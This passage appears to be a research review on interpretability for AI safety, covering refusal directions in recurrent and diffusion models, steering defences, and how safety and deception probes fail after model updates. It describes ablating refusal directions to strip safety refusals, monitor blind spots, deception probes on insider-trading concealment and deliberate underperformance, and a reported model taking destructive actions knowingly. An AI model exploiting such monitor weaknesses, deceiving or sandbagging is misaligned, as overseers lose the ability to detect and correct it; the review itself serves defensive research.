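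Results from Codestral-Mamba 7B, a code model, show that refusal depends on the training recipe. Its layers are a newer version of Falcon-Mamba's, but only the distinction between harmful and harmless requests carried over, not the refusals. A probe separated the two kinds of request perfectly, yet the model rarely refuses anything. Steering it toward refusal had no effect at low strength and garbled its text at higher strength.

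To separate the effects of architecture and training recipe, an experiment could train a transformer and a recurrent model on the same text, then make two versions of each with different refusal examples. If refusal directions transferred better between versions with the same examples than between versions with the same architecture, the recipe would matter more. The experiment would also need a newer hybrid than Zamba2, which dates from 2024 and has neither Gated DeltaNet nor Kimi Delta Attention.

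Bosco and Srinivasan tuned the strength of steering as a defence on 64-token answers. At 256 tokens, the same strength left only 10.5% of Falcon-Mamba's steered answers coherent, and no other strength they tried both reduced harmful answers and kept the text readable. Even on short answers, steering was no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector flagged a prompt. The results are more useful as evidence of how models represent refusal than as a basis for a new safeguard.

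### One direction in diffusion models

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) applied Arditi's method to three diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over several passes. They estimated the refusal direction from a single pass over the prompt, then removed it at every layer, token and pass during generation. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 97% to 0% in LLaDA 8B and from 98% to 7% in LLaDA 1.5. MMaDA refused only 26% to begin with and 16% afterwards.

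In LLaDA, the refusal direction appears at the fixed markers before the user's request in a chat prompt, as well as after the request. LLaDA's attention runs in both directions, so activations at the earlier markers can depend on the request, which is impossible in a model that reads from left to right. A direction estimated at these markers reduced refusals to 4%, almost as far as one estimated after the request. A researcher who searched only the end of the prompt would miss these positions.

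The refusal direction seems to represent more than English phrasing, since one estimated on English prompts reduced refusals of Chinese requests from 97% to 1%. But when Shnaidman and colleagues copied LLaDA's direction into Llama 3 8B, nothing changed, and they conclude that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. The test cannot establish this, because they copied the vector without fitting a map between the two models, and separately trained models have different coordinates even when they share an architecture. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, an unmapped direction was almost perpendicular to the target model's own (cosine similarity 0.01), yet the mapped one worked. Fitting a rotation between LLaDA and Llama on shared prompts would be a fair test.

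### When a diffusion model settles on refusing

A diffusion model need not choose the first words of its answer first, so a word's position in the text may not match the pass in which it was chosen. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined both timing and position in LLaDA and Dream. When the models refused, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of passes and the first 2–8% of positions. In a 128-token answer written in 128 passes, that is roughly the first ten of each.

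To test whether early choices matter, they placed a short refusal in the masked answer before the first pass and let the model fill in the rest. They used base models, which have had no safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Base model | No refusal placed | At the start | A quarter of the way in | Three quarters of the way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
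| LLaDA 8B | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Dream 7B | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |

A refusal near the end of the answer still helped LLaDA considerably, because the model could use it when filling in the earlier text. The refusal's position also matters, especially in Dream. In another test, the researchers fixed a single refusal word at a chosen pass if the model already ranked it first. Doing this in the earliest passes lowered the base models' rates of unsafe answers, but doing it after about the eighth had little effect. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "shallow-step alignment", by analogy with the shallow safety alignment of ordinary chat models.

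LLaDA may settle on refusing early partly because of the answers it was trained on. On one benchmark, 97% of its safe answers followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". A stock phrase is easy to predict, so the model is likely to keep it from an early step. A model trained on more varied refusals might settle on refusing later or in other positions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

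In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the top prediction at some early position during writing, but the model kept one in only 4.1% of these answers. A refusal word stayed the top prediction for 7.4 consecutive passes on average, compared with 21.3 when the final answer was safe. A monitor could detect this by tracking the predictions from pass to pass, but would miss it if it read only the finished text.

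Wang and colleagues used the finding to change how the models generate text. If refusal words stay likely for three passes in a row and outweigh words such as "sure", their method locks in a refusal word immediately. On HarmBench, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream, and accuracy on mathematics and news classification barely changed. Those two tasks contain few requests that merely look harmful, so they are a weak test of whether the method causes needless refusals.

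### Steering over many passes

Researchers who steer a diffusion model also have to choose which passes to intervene in. Shnaidman and colleagues found that interventions in the first passes had the most effect, that middle and late layers mattered more than early ones, and that changing the prompt's activations had more effect than changing the answer's.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, recompute the strength at every pass. They use one direction to measure how harmful the current state looks and another to steer. The first is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the second is the difference between safe and unsafe answers to the same request, averaged over several shares of masked tokens. If $s_t$ is the score along the first direction at pass $t$, the strength is proportional to

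$$g_t = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{s_t - \tau}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\delta$ sets how quickly the strength rises. With $\tau = 2$ and $\delta = 4$, a score of 1 gives no steering, a score of 3 gives a quarter of the full strength, and a score of 6 gives all of it. The method steers only positions that are still masked, since changing the activation of a fixed token cannot change the token itself.

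In their measurements on LLaDA, the harmful signal in the answer was weak at first and grew later. This seems to conflict with the finding that refusal settles early, but the two studies measured different things. The model can settle on or reject refusal words in the first passes, while harmful content becomes visible only as the model fills it in. Steering that strengthens only when harmful content appears may therefore come too late to affect whether the model refuses. Lee, Han and Kim partly address this by using a small classifier to check the first block of the answer once the model has filled it in. If the classifier finds the block unsafe, they mask it and part of the prompt, then let the model rewrite the block with steering. Averaged over three kinds of adversarial prompt from JailbreakBench, harmful answers fell from 41.4% to 22.7% in LLaDA but only from 18.5% to 17.3% in Dream.

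The best steering schedule may differ between models and properties. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to track when topic, sentiment and style appear in four diffusion models. In the small model MDLM, topic features reached half of their final growth after 2% of the passes, and sentiment features after 23%. In Dream, all three properties emerged in the last quarter of the passes. Steering mainly in the passes where a property was forming preserved text quality better than steering equally in every pass.

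Refusal words appear in Dream's predictions within the first 8% of passes, long before the features for topic, sentiment and style. The study that tracked those features did not cover refusal. Either refusal develops at a different time from those properties, or features and predicted words reveal different aspects of the same process. Tracking refusal features in Dream with the same method would show which explanation is right and which passes developers should steer.

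## What a change of model does to safety claims based on interpretability

Developers want probes and feature dictionaries partly so that they can make claims such as "our probe would detect deception in this model". A claim like this has four premises:

- Representation: the model's activations differ between deceptive and honest answers.
- Reading: the probe responds to that difference, and not to something that often accompanies it, such as alarming words.
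- Threshold: the score that triggers an alarm catches most deception without flagging too many honest answers.
- Testing: the deceptive answers in the tests resemble those the model would give in use.

Which premises a developer has to check again depends on what changed.

| Change | Premises to check again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to fewer bits | Threshold | Rounding errors shift scores, usually slightly |
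| Fine-tuning or new post-training | Reading, threshold | Directions rotate and scores move |
| New pretraining run | Representation, reading, threshold | The new model has its own coordinates |
| New tokenizer | Reading, threshold, testing | The same text produces different tokens, and different inputs become unusual |
| Recurrent layers, several residual streams or looped layers | Representation, reading, threshold | The property may sit in a recurrent state, or in only one stream or pass |
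| Longer inputs, new tools or greater ability | Threshold, testing | The model meets situations that the tests did not include |

### A silent failure in numbers

Suppose a probe gives harmless messages an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The developer accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless messages, which puts the threshold at 1.645. The probe catches $\Phi(3 - 1.645) \approx 91\%$ of harmful messages, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an update lowers the average harmful score to 2, the probe catches only $\Phi(2 - 1.645) \approx 64\%$.

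Nobody would notice this from the number of alarms. With a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, the probe raises about 50,086 alarms a day before the update and 50,059 after it. That difference of 27 is much smaller than the daily variation of about 200 expected by chance.

The table adds a second update, which lowers all scores by 1. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones.

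| | Average score, harmless / harmful | False alarms | Harmful messages caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 / 3 | 5% | 91% | 0.98 |
| Only harmful scores fall | 0 / 2 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| All scores fall | −1 / 2 | 0.4% | 64% | 0.98 |

When all scores fall, AUROC stays the same, but the developer can detect the problem by running stored harmless messages through the new model. Lowering the threshold to 0.645 then restores the original performance. When only the harmful scores fall, the harmless messages score as before, so the developer needs labelled harmful ones to detect the problem. Lowering the threshold also works poorly in that case, because catching 91% of harmful messages again would mean flagging 26% of harmless ones.

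### Measured losses after real updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a real case that resembles the last row. They fitted probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate, and applied both unchanged to updated versions of the same models. When Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

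Version 0.2 also dropped sliding-window attention and changed a setting of its position embeddings. The base models changed in the same two ways between versions, but the false-alarm rate for them barely moved. The retraining therefore probably mattered more than the new attention pattern, although the two comparisons used different prompts and input formats.

Most of the failures were instead increases in false alarms. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The largest rise, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came when Mistral 7B went from base model to chat model. A deployed probe that flags 15% of harmless prompts is of little use, but users would notice the problem and complain. None of the 18 probes would have seemed out of date judging by AUROC alone.

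*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger losses in AUROC when testing probes for four properties in two chat models. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Compression caused a big drop in 0.8–3.3% of cases, and fine-tuning with small added weight matrices did so in 43–54%. After this fine-tuning, AUROC ended below 0.70, which Duan regards as unusable, in about one case in seven. Probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of all cases, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes for whether the model should refuse in 8%.

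The two studies probably disagree because they read different activations. Duan used the last token of the chat prompt at six fixed layers. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and chose the layer where the probe worked best. At other layers, they too saw AUROC fall by up to 0.11. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation. Its probes for a text's authorship transferred from base models to their post-trained versions with little loss when they read the text's tokens, but only partly when they read the last position, where the model forms its answer. A developer can therefore make a probe of the input more durable by choosing where it reads. A probe for deception, however, may have to read the answer, and Duan also measured larger losses there in a small check.

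A linear probe can still work on a successor model after the direction it was trained to detect has rotated substantially. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose. If nothing else changed, a 30-degree rotation would leave $\cos 30° \approx 87\%$ of the separation between the classes.

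However, the same probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. They were partly detecting the appearance of harm, and they continued to do so after the update. A probe can therefore carry over perfectly and still fail the reading premise in both models.

### Repairs without new labels

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold after scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model. This brought false alarms back to 1% in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, but it did not always restore detection. For the Mistral model with 15.1% false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

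Developers can also map the new model's activations back to the old coordinates, as in the earlier transfer experiments. In Duan's test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, but by the lenient standard of recovering half of the lost AUROC. Shire and Kim tried similar maps and found that a good ranking did not guarantee a correct threshold. The false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a flexible linear map, and in 13 with a rotation. Developers should therefore still check the threshold after realigning a probe.

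### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented use of probes in a commercial product. The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the findings informed probes that Google now runs in versions of Gemini open to users. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each request, because Gemini already produces the activations when it processes the request. Sending the 8% of requests with the least certain probe results to a language model gave fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

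The same work shows how the testing premise can fail even when the model doesn't change. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks that came with very long stretches of code. Long prompts dilute the average. If 100 tokens each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 in a prompt of a million. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, although they had trained it on short prompts alone. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

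Recurrent layers and compressed attention reduce the computation needed for long inputs, so a developer who adopts them will probably also let users send longer texts. The probe would then be applied to new activations and new kinds of input at once, and a test on the old short prompts would check only the effect of the new activations.

### Deception probes and internal audits

Deception is harder to test than harmful requests. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several kinds of deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. They tested the probes on situations outside the training data, in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression best distinguished deceptive answers from unrelated text. Shire and Kim report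 that AUROC was above 0.998, but that a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate still missed 4% of the deceptive answers in one dataset.

A probe that detects one kind of deception may be poor at detecting another. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe scored 0.874 on one insider-trading test and 0.706 on another, but only 0.606 on deliberate underperformance, where guessing gives 0.5. Using the best choice of components from the same activations raised the last score to 0.832. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect underperformance better, but the probe had learned to rely on the wrong components.

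Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to audit models before release. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes experiments with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which map how features influence one another and the output) and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words). *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists features that the auditors labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's analyses of its activations indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

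An audit concerns one model, so a developer who repeats it for each release avoids most of the problems of an outdated probe. The tools still have to fit the model being audited. The dictionary for Mythos Preview came from a snapshot taken during post-training, so any later training could have shifted the features, as the earlier evidence on fine-tuning and dictionaries suggests.

An audit that finds something is also easier to trust than one that finds nothing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, when one could be in the other 70%. They recommend stating what was covered, for instance by saying that no such circuit exists among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 is that something is present, so incomplete coverage weakens it less. The finding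 does not carry over to the next Claude model, which the auditors would have to examine separately.

### Whether developers can simply run the methods again

The optimistic view is that old probes matter little because new ones are easy to train. Tsatsos notes that a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples. In Duan's tests, probes refitted on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the model. Models also tend to change gradually from one version to the next. Across four later post-training steps that Shire and Kim examined, an unchanged probe's false-alarm rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. Refusal directions from transformers even worked in recurrent models once researchers had fitted a map between the two.

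A developer who has labelled prompts as harmful or harmless can reuse them for every new model, because a request stays harmful whichever model receives it. Labels for deception are harder to reuse because they apply to the model's answers. A new model may answer honestly where the old one lied, or the reverse, so someone has to collect and label its answers again. The developer could instead run the old model's lies through the new model, but the new model did not generate them, and its activations may differ from those it has when it produces its own lies. If a more capable model deceives in a new way, there will be no labelled examples until someone detects it.

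Moving a probe to a new model without new labels avoids some of this work. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed texts, called anchors. With 600 anchors, each text becomes 600 numbers whatever the model's width or depth, so a probe trained on one model's numbers can be used on another's. For detecting unsafe answers in one dataset, AUROC was 0.949 on the probe's own model and 0.864 on new ones. For picking the true answer to questions about common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on average. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model could detect the property easily. The misconceptions test is the closest of these to a test of honesty, where labels are hardest to get, so the method does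 not yet remove the need for labels there. All the models in both comparisons were transformers.

A further objection is that developers may replace parts of a model faster than researchers can check their tools on the new ones. DeepSeek-V4, for example, changed three major parts in one release, while the study of refusal beyond transformers used a hybrid model from 2024. For recurrent models, Barez and colleagues list basic open questions, such as whether the state uses superposition and how to trace an effect from one state update to the next. In mixture-of-experts models, changing an activation in one layer may cause later layers to select different experts, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of the new selection.

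Explaining a mechanism takes even longer. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers explained in 2023 what small networks learn when trained on operations from group theory. Another team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Commercial models stay current for only months, so a claim about them that needs a complete explanation will usually come too late. A claim that needs only a working probe can be ready in time if the developer has the labels.

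These delays would matter more if written reasoning became less informative, since developers would then have to rely more on activations. Duan recommends rechecking every probe after any fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues add that a system should switch to cautious responses when one of its safeguards stops working, which requires measuring whether each safeguard works.

### Building interpretability into the model

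Another response is to train the model so that its concepts have known places from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. They first built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. They then placed a concept module between the last transformer layer and the unembedding matrix. It writes the final vector as a sum of concept vectors $e_i$ with strengths $c_i$, plus a remainder $r$ for everything the named concepts do not cover. The choice between two words then splits exactly into separate contributions:

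$$\log \frac{p(\text{greet})}{p(\text{greets})} = \sum_i c_i\, e_i \cdot (u_{\text{greet}} - u_{\text{greets}}) + r \cdot (u_{\text{greet}} - u_{\text{greets}})$$

Suppose a "plural" concept contributes 2.4, the other concepts 0.1 and the remainder 0.3. The total is 2.8, which puts the odds of "greet" at about 16 to 1. Without the plural concept, the total is 0.4 and the odds fall to 1.5 to 1. In an ordinary model, a researcher would first have to find the plural direction and then test whether the model uses it.

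The loss in performance appears moderate. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In smaller training runs covering a thousandfold range of compute, the concept module caused a small loss that did not grow with scale. The module worked with both left-to-right and diffusion models, which suggests that a developer could keep the same list of concepts while replacing the layers underneath. The developer would then avoid much of the work of finding features again after each change.

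It would not settle all four premises. The exact split covers only the last step, and the layers below it, which set the strength of each concept, remain as hard to interpret as before. Some of the prediction also passes through the remainder, where an unnamed property could go undetected, much as the original refusal mechanism remained alongside the built-in safety bit. The concept labels come from text, so a concept that is active on stories about deception may not be active when the model itself deceives. A developer would still have to test for this on every new model and choose a threshold for the alarm.
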